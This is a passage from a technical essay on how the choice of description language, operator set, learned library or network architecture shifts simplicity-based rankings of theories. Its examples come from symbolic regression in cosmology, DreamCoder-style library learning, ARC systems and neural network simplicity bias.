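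Changing the prior had a larger effect. In the 2023 paper, Bartlett and colleagues used the same supernova data to rank the same formulas by six criteria. The 161 equations used to train their language model came mostly from the Feynman lectures and other physics textbooks, and did not include the Friedmann equation.

| Criterion | Winning formula for H² | Friedmann equation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | \|θ₁ + 1/(θ₀ − x)\| to the power \|θ₂\|ˣ | Not in the top four |
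| PySR's score | θ₀x | Not in the top four |
| Node-count code (k ln n) | θ₀xˣ | 37th, 7.1 bits behind |
| Learned prior | x(2x + 1/x)/θ₀ | 4th, 2.5 bits behind |
| Learned prior, with parameters treated differently (two versions) | \|θ₀\| to the power 1/(θ₁ + 2x) | 4th in one version, 2.8 bits behind |

The six criteria produced five different winners. The learned prior removed xˣ from the top four and cut the odds against the Friedmann equation from 136:1 to about 6:1. It also favored dividing by a parameter over multiplying by a parameter, in one case by 0.6 bits, though Bartlett and colleagues note that a different collection of equations could reverse this preference.

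The ranking depends so much on the prior because the formulas nearly agree where there are data. If matter makes up a third of the universe's present energy, xˣ and the Friedmann equation give expansion rates that differ by only about 1% at a redshift of 0.5 and 10% at a redshift of 1. At a redshift of 3 they differ by a factor of 3.4, so even a rough measurement there would distinguish them.

Bartlett and colleagues simulated measurements from a universe that obeys the Friedmann equation to find out how much data it would take for the true equation to rank first. With 20% errors, about the same as in the real galaxy data, it took roughly 1,000 measurements. With 10% errors it took a few hundred, and with 5% errors ten were enough. More data would therefore remove the shift in this case, but 32 measurements with 20% errors are far too few.

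### Inflation: two operator sets and two priors

The clearest experiment on the choice of operators concerns cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of accelerating expansion in the first instant of the universe. In the simplest theories, a single field, φ, drives inflation, and each theory is a formula for the field's potential energy, V(φ). Effectively only three measured numbers test these theories. *Optimal inflationary potentials* (Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) ranked formulas for V(φ) using two sets of operators and two priors.

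Both sets included the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals, exp and log. Set A added sine, square root, square and cube. Set B added a general power operator instead, which allows unusual expressions such as φ to the power φ. The two priors were the node-count code and a language model trained on published theories of inflation.

| | Node-count code | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))) | θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) |
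| Set B | exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))) | θ₀ × φ to the power θ₁/φ |

The same formula ranked first in both sets, but this agreement depends on the node-count code, which ignores operators that a formula doesn't use. That code favors formulas that repeat a few symbols, and this one has only three different symbols in six nodes. If each node's code length were instead the logarithm of the size of the whole set, which is 13 symbols for A and 10 for B, the first-ranked formula among the published top ten would be exp(1/sin √φ) in set A and θ₀ exp(−exp φ) in set B, although by less than half a bit.

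The choice of prior also changed which of two particular theories came out ahead. Starobinsky inflation, a standard model in the field, has the potential

V = θ₀(1 − exp(−√(2/3) φ))²

In set A, the node-count code favors the shorter formula (θ₀ + exp φ)² over Starobinsky inflation by 13.2 bits, while the learned prior favors Starobinsky inflation by 0.7 bits. The data and each formula's fit are the same in both cases, so the change of prior alone shifts the odds by 13.9 bits, a factor of about 15,000. In set B, the learned prior raises Starobinsky inflation from 1,272nd place to 12th.

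The three measurements can still rule out some theories. The node-count code gives the simple potential θ₀φ² a 17-bit advantage over Starobinsky inflation, but the data favor Starobinsky inflation by 64 bits. The data have almost no influence on how the surviving theories rank, because even a formula that matched all three measurements perfectly would fit only 0.4 bits better than Starobinsky inflation. The language and the prior determine that ranking until there are better measurements.

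Sousa and colleagues also raise a problem that no list of operators would solve. Starobinsky inflation can be written as a theory of gravity instead of a potential, and in that form it adds only one term, proportional to the square of the curvature of spacetime, to Einstein's theory. Ranking potentials by length therefore assumes that the potential is the right thing to describe.

### Galaxies, where the fit mattered more

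Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter. A rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. It predicts a relation between the acceleration that visible matter should cause and the acceleration astronomers observe, but it doesn't specify the exact formula between two limits.

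In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira, 2023), the exhaustive search covered 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes. The operators were the four arithmetic operations, powers, exp, square root, square and reciprocal. The data were 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. With x as the acceleration from visible matter, the winner was

θ₀(|θ₁ + x|^θ₂ + x)

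Its description length was 80 bits shorter than that of the best standard MOND formula. To test whether a language more favorable to MOND could reverse this result, we can set the number of bits charged for each MOND formula's structure to zero and leave everything else unchanged.

| MOND formula | Nodes | Bits for its structure | Bits behind the winner | Bits behind if its structure were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
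| "Simple" | 10 | 27 | 80 | 54 |
| "RAR" | 9 | 23 | 84 | 60 |
| "Simple" with the pull of neighboring galaxies | 59 | 202 | 227 | 25 |

Adding an operator to the list could not make any of these formulas beat the winner, because it can't save a formula more than the bits needed to encode its structure. Desmond and colleagues note that including tanh would cut the longest formula from 59 nodes to 45. This would save roughly 40 bits and leave the formula more than 180 bits behind the winner.

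The analysis treats all the measurements as independent, but an error in estimating a galaxy's mass from its light moves all of that galaxy's points together. Counting those points as separate evidence probably exaggerates the best-fitting law's advantage over the others.

Desmond and colleagues also tested the search on simulated galaxies that obeyed MOND exactly. When the "RAR" formula generated the data, 15 other formulas scored better, the best of them by 9 bits. When the 59-node formula generated the data, it scored 187 bits worse than the top formula. The two fitted the data almost equally well, so nearly all of the gap came from the true formula's length in that language. They conclude that the real data can neither establish nor refute MOND, and that measurements over a wider range of accelerations would help more than extra measurements of the same type.

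*The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) includes the same galaxies in a comparison of genetic algorithms with exhaustive search. The 2023 study had combined the gravity of gas and stars into the single variable x before its search began. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) uses the same galaxies but keeps the contributions of gas and stars separate, so its system has to discover that one combined acceleration is enough. Variables are primitives too, and choosing a good one can shorten a law as much as adding an operator.

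### One operator for all of them

One might hope to avoid choosing operators by using the smallest possible set. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, found that a single operator is enough for everything on a scientific calculator:

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

Together with the constant 1, Odrzywołek's operator eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y) can produce arithmetic, powers, roots, logarithms, trigonometric functions and constants such as π, just as NAND can produce every function in Boolean logic. Odrzywołek started with 36 constants, variables, functions and operations, removed them one at a time, and had a computer check whether those left could rebuild the ones he had removed.

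The exponential of x is eml(x, 1), which takes three symbols. The logarithm of x is

eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1))

which takes seven. To check this, work outwards: the innermost operation gives e − ln x, the next gives exp(e − ln x), and the last gives e − (e − ln x), which is ln x.

In a language whose only symbols are eml, 1 and x, each symbol takes 1.58 bits. An ordinary calculator language could have exp, ln, −, 1 and x, at 2.32 bits each. The table compares the two languages, using the direct construction of x − 1 from a logarithm and an exponential.

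| Formula | Calculator symbols | Bits | eml symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 4.6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| ln(x) | 2 | 4.6 | 7 | 11.1 |
| x − 1 | 3 | 7.0 | 11 | 17.4 |
| exp(x) − ln(x) | 5 | 11.6 | 3 | 4.8 |

The calculator language treats exp(x) and ln(x) alike, while the eml language favors exp(x) by 81 to 1. The calculator language favors x − 1 over exp(x) − ln(x) by 25 to 1. The eml language favors exp(x) − ln(x) by about 6,600 to 1, although few scientists would call it the simpler formula.

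These shifts grow as formulas get longer. In the eml language, each additional exponential adds two symbols and each additional logarithm adds six, so ten nested logarithms take 63 bits more than ten nested exponentials. In the calculator language, both take the same number of bits. The invariance theorem doesn't limit this difference, for the same reason as with Boolean formulas.

The smallest set isn't unique either. Odrzywołek found two close relatives of eml that need different constants, and *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) adds others, including a "diamond" operator that needs no constant at all. The choice among these minimal languages still affects which formulas have the shortest descriptions. A single operator does offer a uniform tree that a computer can adjust gradually, as it would a neural network. Odrzywołek used such trees to recover exact formulas from data when the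 trees were at most four levels deep.

### Operators as knowledge of the subject

Many people who use symbolic regression don't regard the choice of operators as arbitrary. Bartlett and colleagues say that the analyst has to choose them using knowledge of the field and basic properties of the data. Someone who studies vibrations, for example, has good reason to include sine. In his later work, Solomonoff saw the choice of reference machine in the same way, as the place where prior information enters.

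Recent studies choose their operators in different ways. *CMBolic* (2026) describes formulas that approximate slow calculations about the oldest light in the universe. Its operators included cosine, for extra precision, but the search rejected formulas with one trigonometric function inside another. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) compares several programs on data about catalysts, using the operators from an earlier study of those materials. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses a list of 25 functions, including the bell curve exp(−x²). Bartlett and colleagues needed seven nodes to express a bell curve when they rediscovered one from test data in 2022.

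Whether this knowledge helps depends on how well it matches the problem. In Bartlett and colleagues' tests on noisy data from known formulas, the prior learned from physics equations needed less data to identify 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), which has a shape common in science. It did worse on √x, which often ranked third, behind x^θ₀, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations.

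A learned prior also depends on how its example equations were selected. Most equations in physics textbooks have survived many tests, but the published theories of inflation are proposals, and at most a few can be right. A prior trained on them therefore measures what theorists like to write. Sousa and colleagues hope that this also reflects what a sound physical theory would produce. Their hope is reasonable when the prior is used to reject nested exponentials, but the prior is weak evidence for preferring one published style of theory to another.

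The defense is also weaker when people choose the operators after seeing the results. *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (2026) used the four arithmetic operations and square root, chosen "after several trials" because logarithms and exponentials had given less accurate and less readable formulas. This is a sensible way to find a usable formula if it is then tested on new data. But treating the result as evidence that spending follows a law without logarithms counts the same data twice.

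One remedy is to count the choice of operators as part of the description length. An analyst who might use any of eight operator sets adds 3 bits for naming the set to the length of the formula. If 20 operators are optional, naming the ones in use takes 20 bits. Under this rule, an analyst can't make a formula look better by trying another set without counting the bits for that choice. Someone still has to choose the candidate sets and write them down before the search starts.

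In all of these studies, people supply the operators and the program only combines them. King describes the harder problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts that its designers never specified. Douglas Lenat worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with his programs AM and EURISKO, and it remains unsolved.

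## Program libraries learned from solved problems

In *library learning*, a program solves problems and adds recurring pieces of code to its own list of primitives. This is one reply to the objection that description languages are arbitrary, because a machine can learn the language from experience instead of a person choosing it by hand.

### How DreamCoder extends its language

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system of this kind. It starts with a few primitives and, typically, 100 to 200 training tasks. Each task is a handful of examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. The system then repeats three steps.

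1. Search for programs that solve the tasks, trying the likeliest first. Programs that are shorter in the current language have a higher prior probability.
2. Look for fragments that recur in the solutions. Add a fragment to the library as a new primitive if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together, and stop when no addition does.
3. Train a neural network to guess which programs suit a task. Half of its practice tasks are real ones, and the other half come from random programs written with the library.

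The second step is two-part MDL, with the library as the theory and the solutions as the data.

Two solutions can share a fragment even when their code looks different, so DreamCoder also rewrites them to expose it. In one example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both contain the same loop, which becomes the primitive *map*, a function that applies a given operation to each item in a list.

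Fragments can also have gaps. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three programs containing 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). All three fit the pattern 3 + α × β, where α and β are the gaps. A pattern's value is roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits, so the best patterns are neither too specific nor too general. The paper's program, Stitch, finds such patterns 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's original method.

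### A fragment of twelve symbols

Suppose the starting language has 16 symbols, so each takes 4 bits. Ten solutions of 30 symbols each take 1,200 bits in total, and each solution contains the same 12-symbol fragment once.

- Storing the fragment's definition once takes 12 × 4 = 48 bits.
- The language now has 17 symbols, so each takes 4.09 bits.
- Each solution shrinks from 30 symbols to 19, and the ten together now take 777 bits.

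The new total is 825 bits, 375 fewer than before, so DreamCoder adds the fragment to its library. If the fragment had appeared in only one solution, adding it would have raised the total to 1,229 bits, and DreamCoder would have left it out. This rule excludes primitives like Lewis's F, which shortens only one theory and has a definition as long as that theory.

Two programs, A and B, could fit the examples of a new task equally well. A has 36 symbols, including the fragment, and B has 30 symbols and doesn't use it. In the starting language, A takes 144 bits and B takes 120, so the prior favors B by 24 bits. With the new library, A takes about 102 bits and B about 123, so the prior favors A by about 20 bits. Solving ten earlier tasks has shifted the odds by about 44 bits, a factor of more than 10^13.

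As in the invariance theorem, a library can shorten a program by only a limited amount. A program in DreamCoder's starting language can include any definitions it needs, so a library can't shorten it by much more than the length of those definitions.

A single example on which A and B disagree is enough to remove the shift, because DreamCoder rejects any program that gets an example wrong. But DreamCoder can only choose the right program if its search reaches it, and each extra bit of length can double the number of programs to try.

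### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing, text editing, drawing and building towers from blocks. In list processing, it built about 20 new routines. It learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and then to sort. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with only the starting primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find the 32-call version.

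DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing test problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. In drawing and tower building, it eventually solved nearly all the test tasks, while no alternative, including a version that couldn't extend its library, solved more than 60%.

The physics experiment used 60 laws and identities from students' revision sheets, each with numerical data that obeyed it. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general operations on lists, and after eight rounds it had found 93% of the laws and identities. It first built vector operations such as the inner product, then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used to write Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

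These results don't separate the effect of the language from that of the neural network guiding the search. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) isolated the language's effect by running the same search on different libraries, without a language model's help. Their LILO system uses a language model to help find solutions and Stitch to compress them. The table gives the average share of test tasks solved.

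| Language used in the search | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting primitives | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| DreamCoder's library | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| LILO's library | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

This is strong evidence that a learned language can help, at least when the test and training tasks are of the same kind, as they were here.

### Libraries for language models

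Shorter code doesn't always help a language model. When Grand and colleagues gave one a compressed library whose functions had labels like "fn_42", its average score on text editing fell from 76% to 53%. Adding readable names and descriptions raised it to 63%. The names change how much probability the model assigns to each program, even though the functions still do the same thing.

Librarian, a system introduced in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses one language model to generate several ways to rewrite a set of Python programs around a shared library. It keeps the version with the shortest total description, measuring length as −log₂ of the probability that a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, assigns to the library and then to each program. The second model is in effect the description language, and replacing it could change which version Librarian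 keeps.

Librarian cut the description length of programs from coding competitions by 47% and their number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) by 34%. The libraries also helped with new problems, raising success on drawing tasks to 69.9%, compared with 49.3% for an earlier library-learning method. However, the programs used 38% of the library functions only once. Librarian scores each rewrite as a whole, so it can keep a function that adds more to the description length than it saves, alongside others that reduce the length.

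Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found a more serious lack of reuse in LEGO-Prover, a system that collects lemmas while turning ordinary mathematical proofs into computer-checkable ones. In 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o-mini, no lemma from the library appeared word for word in more than one proof. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method solved 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. When both used the same amount of computation, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%, which is no real difference. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a system has learned a better language unless the system also reuses what it saved and is compared with a rival given equal computation.

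### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of colored grids. According to *arc_agi*, Eric Pang's write-up of a system, an earlier attempt to apply DreamCoder to ARC used 77 handmade primitives and solved 4.5% of a public set of the puzzles. Pang objects that when a system with a handmade language succeeds, it is unclear whether the system generalized or its designers built the solution into the primitives.

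Pang's system starts with an empty library and asks the language model Grok-4 to write Python programs. It saves the best program for each puzzle and shows promising ones to the model when it attempts another puzzle. After 1,000 training puzzles, the library held 538 programs. In September 2025 the system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, compared with 66.7% and 16.0% for Grok-4 alone. It also cost more than Grok-4 alone, at $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle against $1.01 according to timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), so the library may not explain the whole gain. The system stores whole programs and never compresses them, so its library is closer to a collection of examples than to a new set of primitives.

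Other systems store what they learn in different forms. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ArcMemo*, save ideas from solved puzzles as notes in ordinary language. These notes raised a model's ARC-AGI-1 score from 55.2% to 59.3%. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, train a model on its own attempts, including failed programs relabeled as correct answers to different puzzles.

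Scores have since risen far beyond these. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same method reached 34% with open-weight models, so the result depends heavily on which model writes the code.

Even with an empty library, the starting point isn't neutral, because Python has its own primitives and a language model has already been trained on a great deal of Python. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that "language priors re-enter through the back door" when such a model solves a visual puzzle by writing code.

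### Mixing several languages

Someone who can't decide between languages can use them all. Suppose there are m languages and the i-th gives theory T the probability Pᵢ(T). An equal mixture is

P(T) = [P₁(T) + P₂(T) + … + P_m(T)] / m

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, which is 2^(−L), where L is the length of T in whichever language describes it most briefly. So P(T) is at least 2^(−L)/m, and

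−log₂ P(T) ≤ L + log₂ m

In a mixture of m equally weighted languages, a theory is at most log₂ m bits longer than in the language that describes it most briefly. The extra bits specify which language is used. Mixing 1,024 languages therefore adds at most 10 bits to any theory. If the weights are unequal, a theory is at most −log₂ w bits longer in the mixture than in a language of weight w.

Mixing a library with the starting language can protect theories that the library doesn't suit. In the worked example, the 17th symbol added 0.09 bits to every other symbol, which would lengthen a 3,000-symbol program that never used the fragment by 262 bits. An equal mixture limits that penalty to one bit.

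But the mixture still favors some theories over others. Suppose a second learner starts with the same 16 symbols but practices on other tasks and saves a different 12-symbol fragment, which appears once in program B and not in program A.

| Language | Program A | Program B | Prior favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 144 bits | 120 bits | B by 24 bits |
| First learner's library | 102 bits | 123 bits | A by 20 bits |
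| Second learner's library | 147 bits | 78 bits | B by 69 bits |
| Equal mixture of all three | 104 bits | 79 bits | B by 25 bits |
| Equal mixture of the first two | 103 bits | 121 bits | A by 18 bits |

The two learners started with the same language but disagree by 90 bits. Mixing all three languages favors B, but leaving out the second learner's library reverses the result. The bound compares each theory with its best language on the list, so it doesn't help when the list is badly chosen. For example, if one of 1,024 languages has a 10-bit codeword for someone's favorite theory, that theory takes at most 20 bits in the mixture.

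Adding every possible language to the list doesn't solve this, because infinitely many languages can't all have equal weight, and favoring the simpler ones leads to the same regress as choosing the simplest machine. DreamCoder has the same problem. It prefers libraries with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the starting primitives, which people chose. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they built in components they knew to be useful, and they doubt that learning everything from scratch is the best approach. Even learning the standard list operations from a more basic starting language took about a year of processor time.

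### Favoring what resembles the past

People also choose the tasks from which a library is learned. DreamCoder learned an inverse-square primitive because its physics problems included Newton's and Coulomb's laws. That primitive shortens the description of any other inverse-square law, but a force that falls with the cube of distance still needs its own definition. Formula priors learned from textbooks are similarly biased toward the kinds of formulas in those textbooks. This bias helps when new problems resemble the old ones, but an unfamiliar problem may need concepts that the solved problems never used.

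Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested what happens when the structure of the tasks makes past solutions a poor guide. Sixty people built patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from simple shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern for later use. For half of the participants, each new pattern extended an earlier one. In this condition, an algorithm that saved whatever best compressed its past solutions did almost as well as one that knew the whole series in advance.

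The other half received patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden part, so the last finished pattern was often not the best thing to save. The parts that people saved compressed the whole series better than the algorithm's did, and came close to the best choice in hindsight. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions by anticipating future tasks. The comparison probably overstates how well individuals choose, because it pools the parts that participants saved most often, which filters out many of their mistakes. The researchers have not built an algorithm that anticipates future tasks. Such an algorithm would need a prior over those tasks, and therefore a language for describing them.

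## Neural networks as description languages

Before it sees any data, a neural network makes some functions more likely than others. Any probability distribution defines a code, so these probabilities amount to a description language, even if nobody designed them as one. Unlike DreamCoder's language, this one is not stored as a list of primitives that people can read.

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and an adjustable offset, and passes the sum through a fixed *activation function*. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, tanh, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

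### Random weights in place of random programs

Solomonoff's prior gives a string the probability that a machine prints it when coin tosses supply the program. In a network, random weights replace the coin tosses and the architecture replaces the machine. If P(f) is the probability that random weights make the network compute the function f, then the description length of f is

L(f) = −log₂ P(f)

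The smallest interesting case, a single unit with two inputs, can be worked out exactly. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is either −1 or +1, and the unit answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Each of the three has a 1/6 chance of being larger in absolute value than the other two combined, in which case its term alone determines the answer. Otherwise the unit computes AND, OR, or a version of them with negated inputs. The second column of lengths is for the case where b is always zero.

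| Function | Random offset | Offset fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 3.6 bits | Impossible |
| Copy the first input | 3.6 bits | 2 bits |
| Both inputs are +1 (AND) | 4 bits | Impossible |
| Exactly one input is +1 (XOR) | Impossible | Impossible |

A function that a network cannot compute has an infinite description length. XOR's is infinite for a single-layer network, but a second layer of units would make it finite. The language therefore depends on the architecture and the initialization, meaning the distribution of the starting weights. It also depends on training if, among the functions that fit the examples, training favors different ones than random sampling would.

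### Measurements on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to ten billion sets of random weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 ReLU units. They counted how often each function appeared to measure its probability. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions.

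The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). This formula gives 6.5 bits for the most common function and 134.5 bits for the rarest, a range of 39 orders of magnitude in probability. Most of this range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion can't reveal functions that take much more than 33 bits.

The common functions were simple in that the list of each function's 128 answers compressed well. Their probabilities stayed below a limit of the form 2^(−aK + b), where K is the compressed length and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Common functions also tended to have short Boolean formulas and low *sensitivity*, which measures how often flipping one input changes the answer. These measures don't always agree, and the compressed length depends on the order in which the answers are listed, while the network's own description lengths don't.

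In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias towards simple functions explains why networks generalize by varying it in ten-layer tanh networks. Larger starting weights weaken the bias in tanh networks but barely affect it in ReLU networks. They varied the standard deviation of the starting weights, σ, from 1 to 8. Each network learned from 64 of the 128 possible inputs and predicted the answers for the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly.

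On simple targets, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With σ = 1, each function has a probability of roughly 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the prior. A slightly weaker bias shifts the prior toward complex functions. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 65,536 times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

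Mingard and colleagues estimate that with σ = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, a difference of 83 bits. With σ = 1, the probabilities resemble those of ReLU networks, for which the formula above gives a difference of about 121 bits. Changing σ alone therefore shifts the odds by nearly 40 bits.

Training data can overcome this shift, but only by ruling functions out. A randomly chosen example provides one bit of evidence against a function that is wrong on half the inputs, but only about 0.01 bits against one that is wrong on a single input out of 128. Functions that fit every example keep the same relative odds they had under the prior.

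This calculation assumes that training behaves like sampling random weights until some fit the data. Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by combining the measured prior with an estimate of the likelihood, and the result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. They found similar patterns on two standard image datasets, though those networks were too large for the full calculation. They regard the match as a first approximation, since training can add other useful biases.

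### Changing the activation function

Other parts of the architecture also affect the bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) fed the two coordinates of each point in a picture to networks with random weights and drew the output as a shade of gray. ReLU networks produced smooth pictures whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-curve activations, the pictures became much more intricate as depth and weights increased. Adding each layer's input to its output made the pictures simpler, while multiplying signals together made them more complex. The number of units per layer had no effect.

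These differences carried over to trained networks. In one task, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band. Both the digit and the color predicted the label, so the training data didn't determine which one a network should use. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the color, while networks with a moderate bias relied more on the digit. Another task involved remainders after division by 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks generalized only on the easiest version, but some networks with other activations learned all three after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

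Teney and colleagues also saw distinctive patterns for each activation that their complexity measures missed, and some activations failed even after tuning. This suggests that these networks may rank functions in different orders, rather than differing only in how steeply the probabilities fall. For example, a single sine unit can produce a wave with fifty cycles, but a network with one layer of ReLU units needs about a hundred units to follow the same wave, because its output consists of straight segments with at most one bend per unit. Choosing sine as the activation function has the same effect here as adding sine to the operators in symbolic regression.

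*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) compared three types of network that turn one sequence into another. *LSTMs* read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, *transformers* can draw on every position at once, and *convolutional networks* combine neighboring items. When the training examples fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, LSTMs and transformers leaned towards the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks leaned towards the linear one.

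Suppose every training string is five letters long and the answer is always the third letter. "The middle letter" and "the third letter from the left" both fit. A labeled string of seven letters would distinguish the two rules, but without one, the choice of architecture determines which rule the network learns.

### Languages that agree only on familiar data

Yang and colleagues treat any measure of complexity as a description language if its weights, 2^(−length), add up to at most 1. For a network, they count the bits that specify the architecture plus a fixed number of bits for each learned parameter.

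The paper compares two ways of using a transformer on problems that contain smaller problems, such as add(square(double(2)), 1) in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. A *chain-of-thought* learner writes every step into one long sequence and can read all of it. A *recursive* learner solves each subproblem in a separate context that contains nothing else, and passes back only the answer.

Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one with at most a constant factor more parameters, so the guaranteed error rate on new cases from the same source as the training data gets worse by only about that factor. If the factor is 1.1, about 10% more examples offset this. But for a rule of a million bits, a factor of 1.1 adds 100,000 bits, enough to put many other rules ahead of it in the prior.

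The chain-of-thought learner can also use rules that the recursive learner can't, such as copying a number from a different subproblem. Suppose such a shortcut fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that looks only at the current subproblem. Minimum description length then selects the shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that the shortcut must give a wrong answer on at least one subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears on its own:

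1. Suppose the shortcut gave the right answer to every training subproblem on its own.
2. Applying it to each subproblem alone would then be a rule that fits the data and looks only at the current subproblem.
3. That rule would be no longer than the shortcut, but by assumption every such rule is longer.

In the experiments, both learners used the same six-layer transformer. With enough examples, both were almost perfect on new expressions from the same source, though the recursive learner needed fewer. Yang and colleagues then trained both learners on solutions of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

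| Length of test solution, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%.

Six further tests included a shortcut that was visible only in the full sequence. The chain-of-thought learner scored at least 99.7% while the shortcut worked. When the shortcut stopped working, the learner's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and 70% to 99% of its answers were the ones the shortcut would give. The recursive learner scored between 86% and 99.7% on the same problems.

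This is strong evidence that the chain-of-thought learner had learned the shortcuts. But nobody measured the lengths of the learned rules, so the explanation that it learned the shortcuts because they were shorter rests on the theory. The tests also suit the recursive learner, because the right answer never depended on the surrounding text. If it did, the recursive language would give the correct rule an infinite length.

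### A short solution that training doesn't find

Researchers can choose a description language and train a network to minimize description length in it, rather than accept the language the network already has. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a principled way to do this with transformers. They use a two-part code in which the network's weights are the theory.

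Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. No finite transformer can achieve this for every computable function, but they prove that a family of transformers can approach it as the number of layers and the context length increase. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, and a string of learned tokens before the input holds the program.

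The guarantee has the same weakness as the invariance theorem, since the constant may be large. Another limitation is that it applies to the shortest solution, which training may not find.

Shaw and colleagues tested the second problem on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Their description language encodes weights in fewer bits if they cluster tightly around a few values. They compared networks trained from random weights with one whose starting weights they had set by hand.

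| Starting weights | What training minimized | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors in fit only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Total description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The chosen language favors the hand-built solution by about 2.8 million bits, far more than any of the estimated translation constants between ordinary machines, but training from random weights still didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues found a likely cause in a smaller network, where the clusters merged into one early on, so precise weights took more bits to encode.

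Choosing a description language for networks doesn't ensure that training will find a network with a short description in that language. Parity has a short program, but training from random weights rarely finds a network that computes it for strings of every length. More training data of the same lengths wouldn't necessarily help, because all three networks already fit those lengths perfectly.

### The ease-of-learning invariance thesis

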